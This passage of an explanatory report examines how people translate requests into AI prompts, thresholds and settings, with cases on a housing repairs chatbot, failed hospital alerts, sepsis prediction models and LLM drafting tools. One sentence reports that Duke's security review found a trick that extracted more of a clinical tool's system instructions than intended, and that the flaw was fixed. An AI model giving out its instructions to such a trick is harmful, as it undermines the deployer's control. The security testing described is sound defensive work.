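| Errors that could affect the child's care | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Omissions | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| False fluency (wrong or non-existent words) | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

An untrained interpreter was no better than no interpreter by the first measure. American Medical Network's *Interpreters in ER may limit medical errors* (2012) describes a family friend who told the doctor that a child took no medicines and had no drug allergies, without asking the mother. In terms of the previous section's example, the friend garbled the message without adding any understanding, and the doctor had no way of noticing.

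Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, only 2% of errors could have affected care, against 12% among those with less. Years of experience made no significant difference, much as in the requirements research. These figures are shares of errors, so they don't show how many mistakes a family could expect in one visit. Nobody assigned interpreters to families at random, and 20 visits is a small sample for judging the effect of training. Professionals also have faults that training hasn't removed. According to *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, the most common inaccuracies in studies of medical interpreting are omissions and interpreters' additions of their own reading of what somebody said.

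### How far this carries over to AI

None of these error rates should be applied to AI intermediaries. An interpreter starts from a spoken sentence, and a researcher can check the translation against a recording. No recording exists of what the nurse wants, and she works out some of it only as she answers questions. A librarian's questioning is a closer match, but a library reader can look at the articles and ask for others, whereas nothing on the nurse's screen shows when a name is missing from her morning list.

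The kinds of mistake probably do carry over, because people make them in conversation before any machine is involved. An informaticist can leave out a condition the nurse mentioned or answer a question on her behalf, just as the family friend did. Years in the job alone probably won't make someone good at this either, since the evidence on both interpreters and requirements analysts suggests as much.

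There is little direct evidence about people who use a language model on someone else's behalf. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) reports early results from four pairs of people. In each pair, one person worked on a task, such as choosing a gift, once with GPT-4 and once with a human assistant who could use GPT-4. The assistants asked about the person's situation, why they had said something, and whether a suggestion suited them. They passed on only the parts of the model's output they thought relevant. In return, people told the assistants more about themselves and objected when a suggestion was wrong. With GPT-4 alone, they tended to pick what they liked from a long list and ignore the rest.

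That is the behaviour Taylor's librarians described. However, *Beyond Prompts* doesn't report whether the assistants' help led to better gifts. People could speak to the assistant but had to type to the model, which may partly explain their openness.

### How the interview goes wrong

*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) draws on earlier work to list many mistakes that interviewers make, such as using jargon, staying on one topic for too long, missing assumptions the customer hasn't stated, and ending without a summary. The paper also found that GPT-4o's follow-up questions were no worse than those of trained interviewers.

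Leading questions, which suggest their own answer, are risky mainly when the other person is reluctant to disagree. A reader asked one of Taylor's librarians for something on "contact terminals". The librarian guessed spring terminals, then soldered ones, and the reader said no both times because he meant the wrapped type. The guesses did no harm because he knew exactly which part he wanted and didn't mind correcting a librarian. A nurse whose informaticist asks "So you mean patients who need a carer?" may well say yes, because some of the patients she means do need one. He would then work from his own guess because she had agreed to it. He would learn more by asking her to describe the last patient who should have been on the list.

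Asking the user for a solution is a less obvious mistake. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026) scores interviews for nine faults, including asking for solutions and opening with direct questions about the system. "What should the AI look for?" asks the nurse to make the compromises herself, even though it sounds open and respectful. She'll probably answer with age and living alone.

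Intermediaries can also settle on a solution before they have asked anything. Some knowledge engineers chose their software first, and *Case research on knowledge acquisition* describes how that choice limited what they then elicited from the expert. Librarians did something similar when they redefined a reader's problem to suit the search they could run. Taylor took up one librarian's comparison with chess and pointed out that only the librarian knows the rules. The reader therefore cannot object that a different search would have kept the problem as it was. A vendor's engineer with a product to fit has largely chosen the solution before the first meeting.

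An intermediary may let the person who pays for a system speak for the people who will use it, because the payer is often easier to reach. The analysts in the experiment by Ferrari and colleagues could talk only to the camp administrator, so they had to guess what camp workers and parents would want. On average, they wrote 27% of their statements for workers, compared with 9% in the original list, and 17% for parents, compared with 25%. Two analysts left out the workers altogether, and four left out the parents. Sixteen wrote statements for the children at the camps, who weren't supposed to have access to the system.

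Taylor's librarians faced a similar problem when a vice-president for research sent a capable researcher to the library as a messenger. The researcher often didn't know why the vice-president wanted the information, so the librarian had to find a way to bring the vice-president into the conversation without embarrassing the researcher.

A knowledgeable and sincere stand-in can still be wrong. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes work on a program to explain migraine to people who have it. Neurologists told the team, which included Forsythe, that patients knew little about their condition and mostly needed textbook information about how migraine works and what the drugs do. Instead of relying on this advice, the team spent 70 hours observing consultations and interviewed 12 people with migraine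 away from the clinic.

Patients knew a great deal about their own migraines. Their most urgent question was whether they had something like a stroke or a brain tumour. The neurologists had put how migraine and the drugs worked first, but it came last in the order of concerns that the team worked out. Twelve interviews can't establish that order for everyone, and Buchanan and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. They also found that patients tended not to tell their doctors about their fear of a stroke or tumour, which was a good reason for the neurologists' mistake. The team designed the program to address this fear for every user, whether or not they asked.

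The nurse is also a stand-in. She knows her patients far better than a hospital manager does, but she sees them only on the ward, and the problems she wants to prevent happen after they leave. To find out what goes wrong at home, the informaticist would also need to talk to some discharged patients.

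## Turning a request into prompts, rules and settings

After the interview, the intermediary has to write instructions that the system can follow. Suppose the repairs manager at an English social landlord wants a chatbot that will "answer tenants' questions about repairs, and pass on anything urgent". An experienced colleague would know what she meant, but the intermediary who builds the chatbot (the builder) has to make at least six choices that her request leaves open.

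| Choice | One reasonable version | Another reasonable version | Would the manager see the choice as hers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | "Be brief and reassuring" | "Ask who lives in the home before you answer" | Partly. She would care about the tone, but might not expect it to affect who gets help |
| Documents the model may consult | The landlord's repairs policy | The policy and current government guidance | Yes, if someone asked her |
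| Tools it may use | None, so it can only reply | It can look up tenancy records and book repairs | Yes for bookings, perhaps not for records |
| Definition of "urgent" | A list: gas, flooding, no heating | Anything a sensible landlord would fix within a day | Yes |
| Threshold for passing a case to a person | Pass it on if it is probably urgent | Pass it on if it might be urgent | Probably not, because it sounds technical |
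| Test cases | Twenty messages the builder makes up | Two hundred real messages sorted by repairs staff | Probably not |

The last column is a guess about a typical manager. If it is roughly right, the builder alone will choose the threshold and the test cases, although both affect which tenants get help.

### What counts as urgent

English law already has something close to a definition of an emergency hazard. Under Awaab's Law, a set of repair deadlines for social housing, landlords must investigate an emergency hazard and make it safe within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, according to the UK government's *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector*. They have 10 working days to investigate a "significant" hazard. Under the UK government's *Awaab's Law Phase 2 Guidance to support triaging of hazards*, an emergency is whatever a "reasonable landlord" would make safe within 24 hours. Courts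 can hold landlords to that test, but it doesn't list which hazards are emergencies.

Shelter's *How Awaab's law changes the rules on hazards in social housing* points out that a hazard that wouldn't normally be an emergency can become one because of who lives there, such as a young child or someone who is pregnant. The system's builder will be tempted to define emergencies with a list of hazards like gas, flooding and heating, because a list is easier to write and to check. But a tenant might write that the bedroom wall has gone black again and the baby's cough is worse, which matches nothing on that list.

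The choice of tools also matters. If the chatbot can't look up tenancy records, it learns about a baby only when the tenant mentions one or the chatbot asks. The UK government's *Awaab's Law guidance for tenants in social housing* tells tenants to give their landlord as much information as they can about the hazard and who lives in the home, but many tenants won't have read it. The builder can tell the model to ask, though models often don't ask when they should. *CARE-Bench* tested 11 models on patients' messages, with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The instruction improved the overall scores of 10 models, but models given it asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right response.

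Documents also go out of date. At first, the only significant hazards the law covered were damp and mould, and Shelter says it would cover more from October 2026. A chatbot that relies on a policy from summer 2026 could keep giving tenants the old rules.

### Two thresholds for the same request

Suppose tenants send 1,000 messages a month, and 40 of them describe a real emergency. The model scores each message from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be urgent. The builder could pass on everything that scores at least 30, or only what scores at least 70. With invented but realistic numbers, the results might look like this:

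| Each month | Threshold of 30 | Threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages passed to a housing officer | 228 | 60 |
| Emergencies among them | 38 | 30 |
| Emergencies missed | 2 | 10 |
| Officer's time, at 15 minutes a message | 57 hours | 15 hours |

With the lower threshold, eight more tenants get help in time, but an officer has to work 42 more hours, or about five for each extra emergency found. The lower threshold also leaves 190 tenants with routine problems waiting for a person, when the chatbot could have answered them at once. An officer who finds an emergency in only one of every six messages may start to skim them, a familiar problem with hospital alerts.

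Both thresholds are defensible, and choosing between them means deciding how much staff time an emergency is worth. The manager should make that decision, but she may never learn that anyone made it. If she judges the chatbot by the messages that reach her staff, the higher threshold will look better, because half of the messages it passes on are real emergencies and the ten emergencies it misses never reach them.

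Many builders will write "pass on anything urgent" in the system prompt instead of setting a number, and the threshold will then vary by model. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that underrated fewer emergencies were also more likely to overrate the urgency of other cases. A builder who switches to a cheaper model may therefore change the threshold without meaning to.

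### When several people encode the same text

Another builder might have turned the manager's request into a quite different chatbot. The closest evidence on how much builders differ comes from people who turned legislation into computer code, which has to be more precise than a prompt.

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act as if–then rules. They already worked together on a project of this kind. In the first week, each encoded four sections without contacting the others. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections. Witt and colleagues measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common, both before and after tidying the code, for example by standardising names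 and tenses.

| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the disagreement was cosmetic. Tidying alone raised the similarity of the first week's terms from 4% to 40%, and rules that look different can have the same effect. But some differences could change the law's meaning. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. Only two of the three coders wrote a duty where the Act said that someone "shall" consider certain matters.

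The two-hour meeting probably helped a great deal, but the sections were different in the second week, so we can't credit the whole improvement to it. The experiment also had only three participants, and it measured whether they agreed, not whether they were right.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, did check whether the results were right. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from US bankruptcy law and asked for a tool that people could use to find out whether the excerpt applied to their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. A correct tool had to consider each kind of debt separately, and courts don't disagree about that.

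Only two of the 15 tools did so, one from each type of team. Some of the computer scientists' tools implied that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. Others treated anyone who had ever paid child support as ineligible for bankruptcy.

Much of what the law students knew was lost when they wrote it down for their programmer partners, though they didn't misstate the law when they discussed it directly. One student drew a flowchart that ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt, so the tool never asked those users about student loans. The programmers treated these documents as final, sometimes despite their partners' spoken corrections. When one law student pointed out a fault, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the written questions.

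The excerpt also contained the vague phrase "undue hardship". People can have student loans cancelled if repaying them would cause such hardship, which judges interpret case by case. No team of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. All six law students did, but five of their teams then made the test stricter than the courts do, partly because they thought a computer needed clear categories. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled loans for people who weren't poor by that measure.

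"Reasonable landlord" is the same sort of phrase. The builder can put it in a language model's prompt unchanged, so he has less reason to narrow it than a programmer would. But he still has to test the chatbot, and it is much easier to test whether it recognises the word "gas" than whether its decisions match a reasonable landlord's.

In the one successful mixed team, the law student asked how the code worked, and the programmer kept asking about the law. This is a single case, but it fits the rest of the evidence that having an expert helped little when the two partners divided the work and stayed out of each other's half. The teams were students with a few hours to spend, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded commercial projects. Encoding can also go well. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that Mlang, software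 that runs French tax rules, passed all 476 usable test cases for 2018, which the tax administration's lawyers had written.

Published database searches suggest that more time doesn't remove the errors either. Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, examined the searches behind 137 reviews of medical research. These searches are supposed to find every relevant study, but 92.7% of them contained an error, and 78.1% contained one that could make them miss relevant articles. An earlier study found errors in 90.5% of the searches behind reviews in the Cochrane Library, which has a reputation for high standards.

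Most of these errors were omissions. A synonym was missing in 54.0% of the searches, and a variant of a word, such as a plural, was missing in 49.6%. Only 2.9% showed a mistake in working out which concepts to search for, so the searchers mostly understood the question but left something out of the query. They were not necessarily librarians, and the study doesn't show how many articles each search lost. A language model is also much better than a database at recognising that "black stuff on the wall" means mould, so the builder doesn't need to list synonyms, though he can still leave out a whole condition.

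### Wording and omissions in prompts

Models can fill in some of what a builder leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice, and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about bad weather. "Treat damp as urgent if there is a baby in the home" is another such requirement.

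Writing every requirement into a prompt can also make a model less likely to meet each one. GPT-4o and a Llama model met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt contained no others. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but if a builder adds a line after every complaint, the model may still follow the earlier lines less reliably.

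Two prompts with the same meaning can also produce different behaviour, a problem that *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, describes as changing form in later models without going away. How much wording matters varies a lot between tests:

- *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether job tasks were exposed to automation. With three rewordings of the system prompt, its yes-or-no answers matched the original ones for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of 1,000 tasks.
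- In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a test of AI agents in public-service settings, a Qwen model said that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs in one scenario. With one rewording this fell to 0%, and with another it rose to 100%.
- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about which of two problems to deal with first, and its results held up.

The Qwen result is the most dramatic but the weakest evidence, because it rests on ten runs per wording and the prompts gave the model no definite task. The figures from *Global Automation Atlas* are closer to the housing chatbot's job of sorting messages, but they probably overstate the risk for a landlord. The sample had equal numbers of tasks at each level of exposure, whereas most repair messages are plainly routine. Most of the changed answers were also near misses. Wording would matter most for borderline messages,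 such as the one about the baby's cough.

More exact language may help. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and links stable output to specialist terms and explicit instructions about what to do. For the housing office, that would mean replacing "pass on anything urgent" with something like "transfer any emergency hazard under Awaab's Law to the duty officer". The manager would probably never have put it that way, so an intermediary's rewording could improve the request here.

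### Why the errors are hard to see

A chatbot that wrongly treats a dangerous socket as routine will still thank the tenant and offer a date for the repair. The reply reads as well as a correct one, and the tenant cannot tell that someone would have come that day under a different setting.

The manager is not much better placed. She could read the system prompt, since it is in English, but couldn't predict from it what the model would do. The threshold and tool permissions may be in code that she can't read.

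Builders also miss their own errors. None of the participants in the study by Escher and colleagues recognised the mistakes in their tools. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 were willing to put their tool on a public legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record its output as the official outcome of a case. Four of the six law students accepted the use on a website, but none accepted the use in court. Yet in half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

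Repeating a test with the same prompt may not reveal that the results depend on its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from a list of borderline candidates. Some chose nearly the same genes each time they received the same prompt, but very different ones when the prompt was reworded with almost the same meaning. A builder who tried only one wording would have seen consistent results and had no reason to doubt them.

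The model itself may also change. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of several models the same prompts for grading how well passages answer search queries. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries, and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a different prompt, the same update improved agreement on both sets. Other updates did much less damage, and the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% of judgements with the first prompt.

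Some newer versions applied the same criteria more strictly. Yu and colleagues used a Gemini model to classify the errors that newer versions of Gemini Flash made on cases older versions had got right. With the more detailed prompt, a third of these errors came from grading a marginally relevant passage as completely irrelevant. If a new model applied "urgent" more strictly, it would class more borderline repairs as routine, even though the housing office had not changed the wording.

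Model updates are more likely to disrupt requirements that nobody wrote down. Yang and colleagues found that performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 14% less likely to mention customer support information when the prompt didn't ask for it. A landlord whose chatbot had always given out the emergency phone number might not notice that it had stopped.

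Model companies don't always announce such changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. That suggests an unannounced change, though a single failure could also be chance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that problems after updates can go undetected until users complain. It recommends using a fixed model version where possible and rerunning a set of tests after every update. A fixed version is only a temporary solution, since companies retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026).

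The choice of test cases therefore matters long after the builder has left. The manager can't check the configuration, but she can read 200 old messages from tenants and say which ones should have gone to a person. If the office keeps her answers and runs the messages through the chatbot after each update, it can see whether the chatbot has changed which messages it treats as urgent. The check works only for the kinds of message she included, so the one about the baby's cough has to be among them.

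## Clinical informaticists and the settings of hospital AI

Hospitals were configuring software to do what clinicians wanted long before language models. Much of that work went into clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations about a patient. When a paediatrician wants a reminder to test a child's blood for lead, for example, the hospital has to turn that request into a rule about ages, test codes and dates. Informatics departments still maintain such rules, and some now write prompts as well.

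In the United States, doctors can become board-certified in clinical informatics. In *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists*, Deliberato, Tachinardi and Mendonça (2026) list ten core areas of competence, including decision support, data standards, privacy, law, usability and project management. Project management includes gathering users' requirements, and another area, organisational change, includes mapping how staff work, so a certified informaticist should have studied interviewing users as well as software. The list mentions AI but not prompt writing. Deliberato and colleagues say most training programmes and certifications predate the wide use of AI and don't prepare people for today's needs.

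### From a request to a live tool

Hospitals don't all follow the same process. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Making shiny objects illuminating*, describe the management of AI in US health systems as intake, review, implementation and monitoring. For higher-risk uses, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, also call for silent testing, in which a tool runs on real cases but staff don't see its output. The nurse's morning list might go through these steps:

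| Step | What happens | Who would usually be in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The nurse describes the problem, and the hospital decides whether to work on it | Ward managers and the informatics department |
| Committee | Reviewers consider safety, privacy and whether the tool is worth having | An AI or decision-support committee, with the security and compliance offices |
| Build | Someone writes the prompt, chooses the data and sets the threshold | The informaticist, with analysts and the vendor |
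| Silent testing | The tool makes a list each morning that the ward doesn't see | The informaticist, with clinicians to judge the lists |
| Launch | The ward gets the list and some training | Ward managers and the informaticist |
| Monitoring | Someone checks for errors, and repairs or withdraws the tool | The informatics department, relying partly on complaints |

Patil and colleagues list judging whether a patient is ready for discharge as a higher-risk use, so the nurse's tool would probably need silent testing. The informaticist could run it for a month while she keeps her own list, then go through the differences with her. He would learn most from the patients who appear only on her list.

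Testing, approval and launch can overlap. Duke University Health System's Scout is a language-model tool that answers a clinician's question about one patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a randomised trial and a limited launch both began in September 2025. The security office approved Scout on 3 April 2026, and the committee that oversees decision-support algorithms confirmed it on 27 April. By then more than 200 people had access under a research protocol that required their consent. On 9 July Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts, whose holders first had to take a course of about 11 minutes.

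Approval from Duke's security reviewers covered only part of Scout's risk. They tested whether data could leak between patients and whether someone could trick the model into producing harmful text. Among other problems, they found a trick that revealed more of the system's instructions than Duke intended, and the team fixed this before the wider launch. The reviewers didn't assess whether Scout's medical content was correct, because Duke tested that separately.

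Duke's team also controls settings that a doctor may never think about. Between May and July 2026, it replaced the option to search a patient's whole record with a two-year window. Searching the whole record cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window, so cost may have been one reason. A doctor who relies on the two-year window won't find a note from five years ago about a bad reaction to an anaesthetic.

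Even with Scout, the nurse would have needed an informaticist to get her list. Duke left registered nurses out of the July launch, though some had used Scout earlier, and the tool could work on only one patient at a time.

### A thyroid alert that stopped working

The best-documented failures involve older alerts. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including one that went unnoticed for more than three years.

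The alert was for patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive. The hospital wanted these patients to have a thyroid test every year, so its software suggested the test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The rule identified the drug by its internal code, 40.

In November 2009 the code for amiodarone changed to 7099, and nobody updated the alert rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the alert wasn't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so at first nothing seemed wrong. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients replaced them.

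Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the software. He tried to show the alert on test patients who should have triggered it, but it did not appear. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

The alert fired 23,519 times during the fault. Wright and colleagues estimated from its normal pattern that it should have fired 33,293 times, which leaves 9,774 missing alerts, or 29%. One patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly, so the number of patients affected was probably smaller. The study is good evidence of a malfunction, but the researchers didn't measure how many patients missed a test or became ill as a result.

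Whoever first wrote the rule had translated the doctors' wish correctly. The rule failed because someone working on another part of the system changed a code it depended on. A language-model tool can fail in the same way. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a hospital changes its note template, and a tool that writes discharge summaries becomes less accurate. The informatics director sees accuracy fall below 95% on a dashboard and restores the previous version. Catching the problem this way requires someone to measure accuracy continually, which is harder than counting alerts.

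### Why missing alerts are hard to notice

After finding the thyroid fault, Wright's team graphed how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had fired and looked for odd patterns. The four malfunctions they describe were discovered in very different ways.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, after more than three years |
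| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing over 850 days | From the graphs, after someone had already removed the conditions |
| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade had an unexpected side effect | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained immediately |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart disease | A separate drug-classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts over 19 days | Users began complaining almost immediately |

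Clinicians quickly reported alerts that shouldn't have been there. During the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed alerts for a mammogram and a smear test, which any doctor would notice. But a doctor who sees no reminder about lead has much less reason to suspect a fault, since most patients don't need most reminders.

The lead alert was also hard to investigate. The hospital group's knowledge engineers, the staff who edited rules, were supposed to record every change, but their log had no entry for this one. An automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find the earlier version of the rule. They suspect that someone had meant to edit a different rule. Tests at the time would have covered only the intended rule.

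To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, who are usually doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields each contributed to malfunctions at 18 sites. Users' reports revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, but ongoing testing did so at only nine. Eighteen respondents were "not very" or "not at all" confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

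The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people who had seen faults may have been more likely to answer, which would overstate the problem. But the survey could also understate it, because hospitals that learn of faults mainly from users will miss many cases where an alert fails to appear.

Later work found similar faults elsewhere, including some that dated from when the alerts were built. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, report that organisations struggled to define, build and maintain alerts correctly. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases involving how a patient takes a drug. Often the list behind an alert included forms of a drug that don't spread through the body. A doctor who asks for a warning about "patients on steroids" probably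 means tablets and injections, but a rule built from her exact words could also include people using a steroid cream for eczema.

### Choosing a threshold for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose record software many US hospitals use, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hospitals could alert staff whenever a score passed a threshold.

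In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported much better performance.

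*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two emergency departments, found that at standard alert thresholds the model identified 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At these rates, if 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model finds about 23, misses 47 and raises false alarms for about 170 others.

Lowering the threshold involves the same trade-off as in the landlord's chatbot. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) measured it for a different model in an emergency department:

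| Alert when the estimated risk is at least | Sepsis cases found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.4% | 9.6 |
| 4% | 79.0% | 11.2 |
| 3.6% | 80.1% | 12.0 |

At the 5% threshold, 5.8% of alerts were correct, or about one for every 16 false alarms. That implies just under 0.8 sepsis cases a day. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 3.6% would find one more case roughly every five weeks and add 80 to 90 false alarms in that time. A committee that knew only the average of 16 would badly underestimate how many false alarms the change would add for each extra case found.

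Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counted as a case. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. Testing the model first required a definition of "sepsis", much as the landlord's chatbot required a definition of "urgent".

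Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but a hospital still couldn't safely copy another's threshold.

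| Health system | Score needed to find 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A threshold of 25 would have found fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three, although all four had already adjusted the model to their own patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the test left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases was only about 42% of all cases.

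False alarms remain common. Unless the hospital silenced some alerts, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found about 24 false alerts for each true one at Tufts, using a threshold of 25.

Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy, because the sites were already showing its alerts to staff. An alert might prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, which the researchers used as signs of suspected infection. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, since sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch and the sites had already been using the old model's alerts. Silent testing would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study also didn't measure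 whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. An informaticist at an organisation still using the old version could do a lot of good by asking why it hasn't switched.

### Prompts written by informatics teams

Language models have given informatics teams a new kind of setting to write, the prompt. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes work at NYU Langone Health on a prompt for the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. Three physician informaticists, a doctor training in informatics, two hospital doctors and a data scientist revised the prompt over six weeks. The doctors tested it on patients they had recently treated, so they could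 notice when a summary left out something important.

Ten junior doctors then edited summaries of 100 stays, without knowing whether the model or the patient's own doctors had written them. They had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit each summary. On average, they changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Senior doctors compared the edited versions and found the model's more complete. But they judged that the doctors' version had fewer invented or mistaken details in 52 of 200 comparisons, and that the model's had fewer in 19. Most of these differences were slight, but some of the model's errors remained after a doctor had edited the summaries.

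A better prompt couldn't have fixed all of these errors. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, couldn't read the full record of a long stay at once, so Epic's tool gave them summaries of summaries, and the models often confused the order of events. Newer models can read much more at once. The study didn't compare the final prompt with earlier ones, so it doesn't show how much the six weeks of work helped.

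A team at Ohio State University had less success with draft replies to patients' messages. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes how informatics analysts worked with six primary care clinicians to revise Epic's suggested prompt for GPT-3.5, over five rounds for general messages and four for clerical ones. In each round, the clinicians read drafts beside the patients' messages, then met the analysts to discuss what to change.

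The later rounds seemed to make little difference. Of 201 drafts from the last two rounds for each type of message, 148 (74%) still had at least one fault. The most common fault was wrong or unsuitable information. One patient asked about donating a kidney, but the draft gave information about donating blood. Two clinicians had dropped out early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool.

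Part of the problem was that the model could see very little of each patient's record and no clinic notes. The hospital had restricted its access because of privacy, cost and time constraints. Lee and colleagues think fuller access would have helped with some errors, though not with drafts that missed the point of a question. The pilot did achieve its purpose, which was to find out whether the tool was worth buying.

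Informatics teams don't control everything about these tools. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) reports that in a Dutch hospital that used Epic's software to draft replies, Epic had chosen the four categories of message, each with its own prompt. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. Several of the studies it covers recommend revising the prompts repeatedly.

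At Duke, clinicians write their own prompts. The trial used newer models than the NYU and Ohio State work. Scout cut task time by 37.6%, and its answers were at least as accurate as those produced without it. Reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found none that it had made up. Even if those claims were a random sample, the true rate of made-up claims could be as high as about 1.6%.

Letting clinicians write their own prompts removes a person who might misunderstand them, but it also makes the clinicians responsible for the wording. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested an older model, Llama 3.1, on 1,664 questions about patients. The model answered 95.3% correctly, but in 38 cases it answered one wording of a question correctly and another with the same meaning incorrectly. Scout's users had saved 752 prompts for reuse by August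 2026. If colleagues use a doctor's saved prompt, she becomes an intermediary too, and a flaw in her wording affects their patients as well as hers.

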